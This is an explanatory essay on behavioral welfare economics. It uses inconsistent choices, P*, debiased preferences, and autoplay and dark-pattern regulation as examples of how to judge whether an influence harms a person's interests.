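# Behavioral welfare economics as a standard for judging influence against a person's interests

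## Why inconsistent choices make a person's interests hard to define

Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge whether people are better or worse off when their choices are inconsistent. In standard welfare economics, which is used to compare how taxes, prices and regulations affect people, economists treat the option a person chooses as better for them than the one they reject. But psychologists and behavioral economists have documented many cases in which people choose differently depending on how a question is worded, what happens if they do nothing, or whether a burden falls today or next week. Anyone who says that an advertiser, a government form or a recommendation algorithm influenced someone against their interests needs an account of those interests, which inconsistent choices do not directly provide.

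### Reading interests off choices

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the Stanford economist Douglas Bernheim sets out the standard approach as three premises: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences lie behind those judgments, and people choose in order to benefit themselves. Suppose a policy will lead a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Under these premises, whether this is good for her is a factual question about whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich. If she would, she is better off with the salad, and the economist can conclude this without a theory of nutrition or of the good life.

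Economists call inferring a person's preferences from their choices revealed preference. It works only if the choices are consistent. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*, a person who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and leave X from any other set containing both.

The axiom is enough to build a ranking. Say that Norma always takes exactly one dish, and that from pairs she takes salad over sandwich and sandwich over soup. If her choices satisfy the axiom, she must take the salad from a menu with all three, because she has already passed over the soup for the sandwich and the sandwich for the salad. She has then taken salad while soup was available, so the axiom rules out her ever taking soup and leaving salad. Her ranking is salad, sandwich, soup, and an observer can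 work it out without asking her anything. The general result, which Schenone (2023) restates and then critically examines in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, is that choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking explains them all. A complete ranking compares every pair of options. A ranking is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z.

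The argument about Norma used her choices from pairs and from a set of three, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that social scientists can rarely observe people choosing from all the relevant sets. When some of those choices are unobserved, social scientists need the strong axiom, which extends the ban on reversals to chains of choices of any length.

A person can violate the weak axiom without being foolish. Schenone repeats an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered chicken or steak tartare takes the chicken, but switches to the tartare when frog legs are also on the menu. The diner takes the frog legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to make raw beef worth the risk. An observer who saw only the orders would record an inconsistency, even though neither order was a mistake.

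### Framing, defaults and present bias

A frame, which some economists call an ancillary condition, is a feature of a choice situation that can change the choice without changing the options. In Bernheim's illustration, Norman has to order his lunch a week ahead. He may order a salad if asked at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, and a sandwich if asked at 4 pm, when he is hungry, even though lunch is a week away in both cases. Wording can have the same effect. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. With that wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent of a second group chose it. Because different people answered the two versions,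 the experiment shows that wording can change a population's choices. It is a natural inference, but not a direct finding, that many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

A default, the option that takes effect when a person does nothing, is one kind of frame. Suppose an employer enrolls new staff in a pension plan at 3 percent of pay and lets them change the rate with a short form. One worker stays at 3 percent but would have stayed at 6 percent if the employer had started everyone there. Both rates were available in both cases, so the worker's choices violate the weak axiom, and an observer can't tell from them which rate is better for the worker. Filling out the form is a small transaction cost. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list the large effect of such costs among the field's well-documented regularities, but leave open whether it comes mainly from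 people giving extra weight to the present or from something else.

That pull is the third source of inconsistency. Present bias is extra weight on the immediate present, which makes plans and later choices differ. The standard formula comes from Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, who took a model that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had built for the way one generation weighs the welfare of its descendants, and applied it to the successive moments of one life:

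Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

Here uₜ is how good or bad period t is to live through, and Uₜ is the total that guides the person's choice at t. The factor δ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of each successive period by the same proportion. The factor β applies once to every future period, however distant. When β equals 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential discounting, under which people stick to their plans unless they learn something new. Laibson's illustration uses β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582 for the current period and the three after it. Delaying a pleasure from now to the next period reduces its weight by about 41 percent, and each further period of delay reduces the remaining weight by 1 percent.

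Ericson and Laibson use the choice between exercising and taking a nap to show how this produces a reversal. Suppose that, relative to the nap, exercise brings 8 units of immediate discomfort and 10 units of later health benefit, with β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −8 + 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the person naps. Seen from today, exercising tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (−8 + 10) = 1.2, so the person plans to exercise tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, exercising is again worth −2, and the person naps again. The same reversal happens whenever the benefit is greater than the discomfort but β times the benefit is not. A fully naive person, who does not foresee the reversal, will sincerely make the same plan every evening. A person who does foresee it may try to limit their own future choices, for instance by putting savings where they cannot easily withdraw them.

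The formula describes the reversal but doesn't determine which of the two valuations counts. Many economists judge welfare by the planner's view, which drops β, and call this the long-run criterion. Bernheim objects that the same equation could equally describe people who find happiness by living in the moment and over-intellectualize when they plan. He accepts the medical consensus that substance addiction is a problem, but argues that the evidence for it doesn't extend to every case in which people's choices differ from their plans. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" for a similar reason, since "bias" implies that the behavior is a mistake. Some of the mechanisms they list involve no mistake. For example, if a promised reward might never arrive, and the probability of that is uncertain, a perfectly patient person can look like someone with a self-control problem.

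### Why redescribing the options does not help

Bernheim (2008) explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that any reversal in a person's choices is consistent with some stable objective if their well-being may depend on the whole situation in which they choose, as well as on what they choose. Norman's choices, for example, may be consistent because ordering when hungry and ordering when full are different experiences, and he may care about the difference. But each choice then shows only what was best within its own situation, so an observer cannot tell whether moving the person from one situation to another helped them.

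In his example, a person must either split a sum of money fairly with a partner or keep all of it. The person always splits it, to avoid guilt. They might be happier if someone else imposed the unfair division, because they would get the money without the guilt. But their choices could never show this, since choosing to have the division imposed would also make them feel guilty. Their behavior can therefore be perfectly consistent and still give no guidance to anyone deciding on their behalf.

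Bernheim deals with this problem by assuming that people care about the conditions of choosing only insofar as those conditions affect what they end up with, so he treats the conditions as frames. He reasonably presents this as the least problematic assumption. It gives an observer a basis for judging a person's interests, but it will sometimes be false.

Even with that assumption, there may be no hidden ranking to recover. Behavioral economists often suppose that people have true preferences, which their choices express with distortion, or that several sets of preferences compete inside one person. Bernheim finds it more believable that people weigh the many sides of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that they weigh them somewhat differently each time. Someone might then sell a mug for $3 in one frame but hold out for $5 in another. On this view, there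 may be no answer to whether they gain or lose by selling it for $4. The term normative ambiguity refers to this condition, in which a person's choices conflict and nothing in the data determines which of them counts.

### What a verdict on influence needs

A claim that something influenced a person against their interests has four parts: the influence, such as a design feature or a message; a baseline, which is the situation without that influence; two outcomes, what happened and what would have happened at the baseline; and a standard that ranks the actual outcome below the baseline outcome.

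People who argue that a design is harmful often don't say how to judge whether it left someone worse off. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban "dark patterns". The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes these as design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. This description covers the influence and what the person might have done without it, but not whether they ended up worse off. A push can also lead someone to a decision they are glad of. Some tricks are still easy to judge. A false claim that a product has almost sold out, which the draft would also ban, gives people wrong information, and few would defend a purchase that depended on it.

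Addictive features are a harder case. The draft would also add an off switch for them, as Stanciuc reported in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The think tank ITIF (2026) objected that defining such features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use begs the question, because much engaging media, from books to television, might then count as addictive. ITIF also objected that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder. This second objection matters less, because a feature could leave people worse off without addicting anyone. The objection to "excessive" is stronger, because use is excessive only relative to some amount that would have been right for the user, and a standard of welfare has to specify that amount.

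### One viewer, three lengths of video

Autoplay is a good test case because it is a default, starting the next video unless the viewer stops it, and regulators are acting on it. In July 2026 the European Union issued preliminary findings accusing Facebook and Instagram of addictive design, and told their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion, as Stanciuc reported in *EU* (2026).

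A hypothetical user can watch 30, 60 or 90 minutes of video in an evening. How they rank these options depends on when they rank them and whether autoplay is on.

| Situation | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the evening before | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| In the moment, autoplay off | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| In the moment, autoplay on | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The user chooses consistently within each situation, so an observer who saw only one situation could rank all the options and would have no reason to doubt the ranking. But the user's choices violate the weak axiom across situations, because the user picks a different option from the same three each time.

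Ordinary assumptions are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that watching for 30, 60 and 90 minutes brings 5, 10 and 12 units of pleasure that evening and causes 2, 8 and 12 units of tiredness the next day, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 as before. The evening before, β multiplies both pleasure and tiredness, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Pleasure minus tiredness is 3, 2 and 0, and the user prefers 30 minutes. In the moment, β reduces only the weight on tiredness, so the totals become 3.8, 5.2 and 4.8, and the user prefers 60 minutes. If autoplay makes stopping before 90 minutes take one unit of effort, the totals become 2.8, 4.2 and 4.8, and the user watches for 90 minutes. Other numbers and other mechanisms could produce the same table.

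Whether autoplay harmed this user depends on whether 90 minutes of watching, the outcome with autoplay on, is worse for them than 60, the outcome on the same evening with autoplay off. (Using the user's plan of 30 minutes as the baseline would attribute 60 extra minutes to autoplay, even though the user would have watched 30 of those without it.) The user ranks 60 higher when planning and when autoplay is off, but ranks 90 higher when autoplay is on. Choosing the ranking that holds in more situations doesn't resolve the conflict, because the count depends on how many situations the analyst chose to list.

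The answer depends on the standard, and there are five main ones. Under the unambiguous choice relation, which economists write P*, one length ranks above another if the user never chooses the second when the first is available, in any situation the analyst admits as evidence. Debiased preference is what the user would choose without specified mistakes of belief, attention or self-control. Reflective preference is what the user endorses after getting information and reconsidering. The subjective well-being standard sets choices aside and compares the user's reports of their feelings or satisfaction with life. Under the opportunity criterion, the user gains when the set of options open to them grows, whatever they choose from it, so this criterion does not rank the three lengths. Autoplay leaves all three on offer, so a complaint against it under this criterion would have to show that stopping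 had become too hard to count as an open option.

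## Welfare as what a person chooses under every admissible condition

The unambiguous choice relation, P*, is the standard closest to ordinary welfare economics. An economist who uses it still infers a person's interests from their choices, but ranks two options only when the person's choices between them agree under every admissible condition. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed it in full in *Beyond Revealed Preference*.

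### How the ranking works

The basic unit is a generalized choice situation, written (X, d), where X is the set of options open to the person and d is the frame. Choosing among 30, 60 and 90 minutes of video with autoplay on is a different situation from choosing among them with autoplay off, because d differs while X is the same. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in situation (X, d), usually one, or several if they are indifferent.

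Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating options from frames by asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, so it belongs to the option. The moment at which the person decides would no longer be part of the choice, so it belongs to the frame.

The analyst then decides which situations to accept as evidence of what is good for the person. Together these form the welfare-relevant domain, G. It may contain every situation that the theory of the person's behavior covers, or the analyst may leave some out. The definition is then:

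x P* y if, in every situation in G where both x and y are available, the person does not choose y.

One contrary choice removes a ranking, so if Norma even once chose soup in an admissible situation with salad on the menu, salad does not rank above soup. When her choices satisfy the usual axioms and don't depend on the frame, P* is the same as the ordinary revealed preference ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel assume that the person always chooses something, and that for every finite set of options the domain includes at least one situation in which the person chooses from exactly that set. Together, these assumptions rule out cycles. Suppose salad ranked above the sandwich, the sandwich above soup, and soup above salad. Some admitted situation offers exactly these three dishes. Norma can't choose the sandwich there, because salad is available. She can't choose soup, because the sandwich is available,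 or salad, because soup is. She would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the first assumption. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Every finite menu therefore has at least one option with nothing ranked above it, and a planner who only moves people to higher-ranked options will never bring them back to where they started.

P* can still fail to be transitive. Suppose Norma chooses salad over a sandwich, the sandwich over soup, and soup over salad when offered two dishes at a time, but chooses salad when offered all three. Salad then ranks above the sandwich and the sandwich above soup, but salad and soup are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. An analyst who saw only the pairwise choices would find a cycle and no best dish.

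Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules a choice when it ranks another available option above the one the person chose in an admitted situation. A criterion that ranks nothing also overrules no choice, but P* makes every ranking that can be made without overruling one. If P* does not rank x above y, the person chose y in some admitted situation where x was available, so any criterion that ranks x above y overrules that choice. An analyst who wants more rankings than P* gives therefore has to overrule a choice in the domain or shrink the domain.

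An option can count as best under P* even if the person didn't choose it. In an example loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but walks away with nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps taking nothing was best, or perhaps thirty flavors overwhelmed the shopper. P* leaves strawberry jam and taking nothing unranked, which seems right on this evidence.

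### Money values become ranges

The same reasoning applies to the mug that someone would sell for $3 in one frame but for no less than $5 in another. If the analyst admits both frames, selling for more than $5 is a gain, selling for less than $3 is a loss, and anything in between is unranked. Bernheim recommends reporting this range and accepting the ambiguity.

To evaluate policies, economists often use the compensating variation, the payment that would just make up for a change such as a price rise. Bernheim and Rangel replace it with two numbers. If the payment is above the higher number, CV-A, whatever the person would choose after the change ranks above whatever they would have chosen before it. If the payment is below the lower number, CV-B, the ranking is reversed.

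Their example is a consumer whose valuation shifts with an anchor, such as an arbitrary number that someone mentions before the purchase. The consumer maximizes y + d·v(z), where y is money left for other things, z is the quantity of some good, and the anchor d lies between a low value and a high one. If the price rises from p₀ to p₁ and purchases fall from z₀ to z₁, the compensation at a given d is

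m(d) = (p₁ − p₀)z₁ + ∫ [d·v′(z) − p₀] dz, integrating from z₁ to z₀.

The first term is the extra cost of the units the consumer still buys. The second is the value of the units they give up, minus what those units used to cost. CV-A uses the highest d and CV-B the lowest.

Suppose that v′(z) = 10 − z, that d ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, and that the consumer buys at d = 1. When the price rises from $2 to $5, purchases fall from 8 to 5, and the loss, m(d) = 9 + 10.5d, is between $17.40 and $21.60. An economist who ignored the anchor would estimate it at $19.50. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such ranges converge to the ordinary figure as the inconsistencies shrink, so overlooking a small framing effect causes only a small error. Bernheim has also reported an application of the method to pension defaults.

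When only the frame changes and the options and prices stay the same, the range always includes zero. Autoplay is one such change.

### What the criterion implies about present bias

For a person with present bias, the frame is the whole schedule of decisions: what they can settle at each date, and whether they can commit in advance. Suppose the analyst admits every possible schedule, and that consuming nothing counts as zero and everything else as positive. Plan A then ranks above plan B exactly when W(A) is greater than U(B), where

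U = u₁ + βδu₂ + βδ²u₃ + …

W = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + …

U is the familiar valuation from the first period, while W applies β again with each further period. Plan A must have a higher value than plan B even when the analyst discounts A much more steeply.

The reason is that people can face new temptations on the way to a distant reward. Suppose β = 0.6 and δ = 1. Plan A brings 10 units of utility in period 3, and plan B brings 7 in period 2. In period 1, these are worth 6 and 4.2, so a person who can commit chooses A. A person who has to decide in period 2 compares 7 now with 0.6 × 10 = 6 later and chooses B, so the plans are unranked. If B brought only 5 units, A would rank above it, since W(A) = 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 and U(B) = 0.6 × 5 = 3.

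Over long horizons, the criterion ranks very few options. With daily periods and a mild bias (β = 0.95), a reward 30 days away must be more than four times as large as a reward tomorrow to rank above it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that in such cases the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

They get a sharper answer by excluding decisions made in stages and keeping only those in which someone commits to a whole plan on a single date. For an ordinary lifetime budget, the best plan is then the one that maximizes U in the first period. If that period is short, this nearly matches the long-run criterion, which drops β. The first period's ranking prevails partly because nobody can choose their own past, so no choice shows how a person's later selves would rank two plans that differ in what happened earlier. The result supports the long-run criterion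 only for someone who already agrees that staged decisions should not count.

### The video example

The hypothetical viewer ranks lengths consistently within each frame and could face any set of lengths in any frame. Bernheim and Rangel show that in such cases P* amounts to unanimity, so one length ranks above another if the viewer prefers it in every admitted frame.

| Frames admitted | 30 or 60 minutes | 60 or 90 minutes | 30 or 90 minutes |
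|---|---|---|---|
| All three | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| Planning, autoplay off | unranked | 60 higher | unranked |
| Planning only | 30 higher | 60 higher | 30 higher |
| Autoplay off, autoplay on | 60 higher | unranked | 90 higher |

With all three frames admitted, the viewer has chosen each length over each of the others at least once, so no pair is ranked. If the analyst deletes the autoplay frame, 60 minutes ranks above 90. A critic of autoplay needs this ranking, because the viewer watches 60 minutes without autoplay and 90 with it. But 30 is still unranked against both, because the viewer prefers it when planning and likes it least once the evening has begun. If the analyst also deletes the remaining in-the-moment frame, 30 ranks highest.

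An analyst who thinks people only appreciate a pleasure when it is in front of them could exclude the planning frame instead, which would rank 30 below both longer sessions. The viewer's choices are the same in every row of the table, so any difference in ranking comes from the analyst's decision about which frames to admit.

### When influence succeeds

Before autoplay, the viewer's choices ranked 60 minutes above 90. Autoplay then gets the viewer to watch 90 minutes while 60 is still available. Adding this choice to the data removes the ranking an analyst would need to say that autoplay did harm. Under P*, admitting more situations can remove rankings but never create them. So an analyst cannot condemn successful influence until someone excludes the frame in which it worked.

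The same thing happens with whole markets. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the analyst admits every choice, any competitive equilibrium is efficient, in the sense that no feasible alternative ranks above it for everyone. The theorem requires firms to maximize profits but places almost no restriction on how consumers behave, so it covers all the anomalies in the behavioral literature. It holds even if the market produces the frames. The theorem generalizes a central result in economics, but it's weak evidence that consumers are safe from exploitation, because the analyst has agreed in advance not to question any of their choices.

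Bernheim and Rangel anticipate part of this problem. They say that when a domain is very broad, the analyst may have to remove situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". But the analyst was trying to find out whether autoplay manipulates the viewer. Excluding the frame because it made the viewer worse off would be circular, so the analyst needs a reason based on something else about the situation. The same is true for anyone who judges an AI system by what its users choose.

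The viewer can't settle the matter by choosing between the two choice situations, for instance by deciding the evening before whether autoplay will be on. Bernheim and Rangel call this kind of choice a meta-choice. The viewer would make this one in the planning frame, so it can't show that the planning frame is the one to trust. A further choice about which meta-choice to respect would raise the same question, and there is no natural place to stop.

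### Which choices merit deference

In 2008 Bernheim and Rangel were willing to say that choices guide judgments about welfare simply because they are choices. By 2016 Bernheim was starting from a different premise, that people choose what they judge to be best for them, and asking which of those judgments an analyst should respect.

His answer depends on a distinction between direct and indirect judgments. A direct judgment is about something the person cares about for its own sake, and an indirect judgment is about a means of getting it. Suppose Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, so she picks it. Her indirect judgment about the boxes is faulty because it rests on a false belief about their contents, but there is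 nothing wrong with her direct judgment about fruit.

Bernheim calls this characterization failure, which occurs when a person's understanding of the options or their consequences conflicts with information the person has. Such a failure doesn't prove that the choice was mistaken, since Norma might have preferred pears to apples anyway. The choice is a mistake only if she would pick the other box without the failure. The analyst should then exclude that choice and defer to her other choices, even if they look odd. If she knows what each fruit is like and still prefers apples, an analyst who prefers pears has no objective ground for overruling her.

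This gives the analyst a reason to exclude a frame without first assuming that it did harm. Suppose the viewer thinks 50 minutes have passed when 80 have, and would have stopped on seeing a clock. The decision to continue is then a mistake on Bernheim's definition, and once the analyst excludes it, 60 minutes ranks above 90. Another viewer might watch the clock, know how tired they will be tomorrow, and still let the next video play. Bernheim's account gives no reason to exclude that choice, so 60 and 90 stay unranked.

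The second viewer's case shows how limited this account is. A design can work without causing any false belief, by making one side of an experience more vivid or by making it tiresome to stop. Bernheim does not think any single weighting is the true one, so he would leave such conflicts unresolved. That is consistent, but it means we could not use this account to judge much of what people dislike about persuasive design.

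### Modelling how people decide

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant independently developed a similar approach. As Bernheim and Rangel describe it, Rubinstein and Salant's relation ranks x above y if the person picks x from that pair in every admitted frame. It uses only choices from pairs, which are easier to collect, but it can produce cycles. Norma's choices from pairs of salad, sandwich and soup form such a cycle. Her choice of salad from the full menu does not break the cycle, because the relation doesn't include that choice. P* includes it, and so leaves salad and soup unranked.

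Other economists object to ranking options without an account of how the person came to choose. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for basing welfare judgments on a model of the decision process, though they acknowledge that this has its own problems. Limited attention is one reason someone might want such a model. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that a person might notice only x whenever x and y are both available. The person would then choose x every time, and P* would rank x above y, even if they would have preferred y had they noticed it. A viewer who never notices the setting for a 30-minute session could look like someone who never wants one.

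Bernheim and Rangel can answer that a person who overlooks an option has misperceived the set they are choosing from, so the analyst should exclude the situation. The analyst needs to know that the viewer missed the setting, but doesn't need a complete theory of attention to explain why.

Bernheim objects to relying on models because people can agree entirely about behavior and still disagree about welfare. Suppose Norman believes that people pick the most eye-catching option among those that are good enough, while Norma believes that they pick the best option among those that are eye-catching enough. The two theories can have the same equations and make the same predictions, with the labels "good" and "eye-catching" swapped. The general reason, which he gave in his 2008 paper, is that once theorists allow unconventional explanations, too many of them fit any given pattern of choice. This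 is a good argument against trusting a model just because it predicts well. But his answer to the attention problem also requires some knowledge of the decision process, so the disagreement is largely about how much of that process an analyst needs to know.

In *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, Dalton and Ghosal (2011) describe a harder case, in which a person's choices are consistent but still bad for them. The person is deciding whether to drink. Alcohol adds 1 unit of utility and being drunk subtracts 2, so drinking gives them −1, compared with 0 for staying sober. But when they decide, they treat their state of mind as fixed. Whether they think they are drunk or sober, a drink seems to add 1, so they always drink, and P* ranks drinking above not drinking.

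Dalton and Ghosal count psychological states as part of welfare, while Bernheim and Rangel treat such conditions as frames that don't themselves count toward welfare. Dalton and Ghosal prove that Bernheim and Rangel's P* agrees with their own standard when a person who ignores how an action affects their state of mind would choose the same as one who takes that effect into account, though the two would typically choose differently.

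Bernheim's later account could classify the drinker's decision as a characterization failure, because the person ignores a consequence they could know. But excluding that decision would leave no choices in this example, so the analyst would have to find a setting in which the person does take that consequence into account, perhaps by asking them to decide a day ahead. If no setting produced a different choice, Bernheim would doubt the claim that the person is better off sober. He raises the same doubt about an economist who insists that a man who never orders salad secretly prefers it but is a slave to habit. Dalton and Ghosal could reply that the drinker's losses are real whether or not anyone finds such a setting.

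### Treating frames like different people

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accept the P* ranking but also want to rank the options it leaves unranked. They compare it to the Pareto criterion, under which a policy is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Few real policies pass that test, so economists weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Naik and Reck likewise weigh one person's gains as judged in some frames against that person's losses as judged in others.

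They assume that in one frame, which they call the normative frame, the person's choices show what is best for them, and that the planner does not know which frame it is. If the planner can attach a probability or weight ψ to each frame θ, they should choose the option x with the highest weighted total:

w(x) = Σ ψ(θ)u(x, θ)

A planner who has no basis for exact weights can consider a range of plausible weights and choose the option that does best under the weights least favorable to it. If every set of weights is plausible, this means judging each option by the frame in which it does worst.

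The utility numbers from the video example show how much depends on the rule.

| Frame | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Autoplay off | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Autoplay on | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Average with equal weights | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Lowest value | 2.8 | 2 | 0 |

With equal weights, 60 minutes is best. A planner who looks only at the worst case chooses 30. Under both rules, autoplay makes the viewer worse off by moving them from 60 minutes to 90, and the planner can conclude this without excluding any frame. But the weighted ranking puts 90 minutes above 60 if the autoplay frame gets more than two-thirds of the total weight and the other two frames split the rest equally.

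The calculation also assumes that a unit of utility means the same in each frame. Tripling every number in the planning row would change none of the viewer's choices, but 30 minutes would then have a higher average than 60 (5.2 against 5.13). Economists face the same difficulty when they compare one person's gain with another's loss. Naik and Reck suggest measuring gains in money from a starting point where the frames agree, and they set out the conditions under which this works, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

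They show that a planner who gives equal weight to all of a person's successive selves ends up with the long-run criterion, even if present bias is a real preference and not a mistake. Each period of life is "now" for exactly one self, so every period gets the extra weight of the present once, and the extra weight cancels out. This result requires β to stay the same throughout life. It also requires assumptions about how later selves value the past, which Bernheim and Rangel had declined to make because no choice could test them.

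Bernheim's deeper disagreement would be with the idea of a normative frame, since he doubts that people have a settled ranking. Naik and Reck respond that it is hard to define a frame without such a ranking, because a frame is supposed to affect choices without affecting what is good for the person, and this seems to presuppose a fact about what is good for them. They have a point about the definition. But if people construct their valuations afresh each time, there is no hidden normative frame for the planner to be uncertain about, and the weights can only reflect the planner's own view of which choices should count for more.

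## Welfare as what a person would choose without mistakes

When a person chooses differently in two frames, P* leaves the options unranked. Economists who judge welfare by debiased preference ask whether one of the choices was a mistake and, if it was, rank the options by what the person would have chosen without the mistake.

### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized this view in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where they proposed that planners should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They argued that people often make decisions they would have avoided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this view in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but set it out carefully. As they read it, what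 is best for a person is what they would choose if they had all four.

The main attraction of this standard is that a planner can correct people's mistakes without deciding how they ought to live. Showing a household that another supplier sells the same electricity for less helps it get what it already wanted, whereas a parent who rations a two-year-old's chocolate overrules something the child really wants. Sunstein (2020) compares help of the first kind to a GPS device, which gives drivers a route to the destination they choose.

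An analyst can sometimes identify a mistake from people's choices alone. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, whose method Infante and colleagues summarize, infer what people believe from how they bet. Suppose a gambler has watched a fair roulette wheel land on red five times in a row. The gambler can choose to receive either $12 if the next spin is red or $10 if it is black, and chooses black. Someone who prefers more money to less would choose this only if they thought black was more likely than red. The two are equally likely, so the gambler's belief is mistaken. The analyst then infers that the gambler would have bet on red with the correct belief.

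The view is strongest here, because the analyst checks the gambler's belief against a fact and doesn't question the desire for money. But the argument assumes that the gambler wants only money from the bet. A gambler who bets on black for enjoyment may not be making a mistake.

### Three kinds of error

Bernheim and his co-authors separate three ways in which a choice might go wrong. Characterization failure occurs when a person misunderstands the options, as when Norma has a false belief about what is in the yellow box. Optimization failure occurs when a person understands the options but doesn't pick the one that best serves their aims. Norma might know which box holds the apples, want the apples, and still reach for the other box out of habit. Judgment failure would be having the wrong aims. Norma would understand her options and choose what she most wants, but she would be wrong to want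 it.

An observer can test for a characterization failure by opening the box and comparing its contents with what Norma believed, and for an optimization failure by making the choice easier and seeing whether she switches. No comparable test would show that her taste in fruit is mistaken. Bernheim argues that people know how they feel, while others can only guess, because experience is private. He also argues from autonomy that a person's views about their own life should prevail because it is their life, an argument that would still apply if observers could read minds.

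Sunstein objects that regulators rarely deal with choices about ultimate aims. People hardly want even apples for their own sake, as they might want friendship. They also have to choose before they know how an outcome will feel, and they can predict this wrongly. These points leave more room for correcting mistakes than the example of Norma suggests. Sunstein adds that some aims may make a life go badly, for instance if someone dies early and gets little in return. That may be true, but it relies on a view of what makes a life good, so it doesn't show that evidence alone could prove a judgment failure.

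### Putting a price on a mistake

To measure a mistake, an economist first looks for a frame in which the person doesn't make it. Woodford (2017) reports in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science* that Jacob Goldin calls this a revelatory frame. The economist then compares the person's choices in that frame with their ordinary choices. The difference, expressed in money, is the internality, which is the cost that people impose on themselves by mistake.

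Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, set this out for a shopper choosing between an energy-efficient product and an ordinary one. Let v be how much more the efficient product is really worth to the shopper, p how much more it costs, and b the amount by which the shopper undervalues it. The shopper buys it if

v − b > p

A mistake can lower the amount a shopper is willing to pay for a product from v, what it is actually worth to them, to v − b. Without the mistake, the shopper would buy the product if v were greater than its price, p. Allcott and Taubinsky call information that removes the mistake and changes nothing else a pure nudge. Because a pure nudge raises the amount the shopper is willing to pay by b, b can be measured by comparing that amount before and after the nudge.

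A government that can't inform everyone might subsidize an energy-efficient product. Suppose two kinds of light bulb have the same price, and two shoppers each value the efficient bulb at $1 less than the ordinary one. The first has overlooked the electricity bill and, if informed, would value the efficient bulb at $2 more than the ordinary one. The second knows about the bill and dislikes the light. A subsidy just above $1 makes both switch. Leaving aside the subsidy, which is a transfer from taxpayers, the first shopper gains $2 and the second loses $1. The subsidy does more good than harm because the shoppers' average internality, $1.50 ($3 for the first and zero for the second), is greater than the $1 needed to make them switch.

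In general, the best subsidy equals the average internality of the people who are about to switch at that subsidy. Economists use the same rule for pollution taxes, with harm to others in place of harm to oneself. Averaging over all shoppers would be wrong because many will buy the same bulb with or without the subsidy.

### The light bulb experiments

Allcott and Taubinsky used this method to study compact fluorescent bulbs, which last longer than incandescent bulbs and use about a quarter of the electricity. In an online experiment, they gave 1,533 American consumers $10 each to spend. Participants chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 pairs of prices, read some information, and then made the 15 choices again. The experimenters picked one of the 30 choices at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully.

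The treatment group read that eight years of light, including electricity, would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. They then had to calculate the $40 difference in a short quiz. The control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. The cost information increased what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. At equal prices, it raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by about 12 percentage points, to about 77 percent.

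If the information was a pure nudge, these changes measure the mistake, and the best subsidy was about $3 per bulb. But almost a quarter of the informed consumers still chose incandescents at equal prices, and many would have paid much more for them. Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that a ban on incandescents, which the United States had adopted, would harm these people more than it helped those who had overlooked electricity costs. This held under most, but not all, of the alternative assumptions they tried, and the calculation left out the benefits of reducing pollution. Woodford concludes more generally that evidence of a mistake isn't enough to justify banning the choice.

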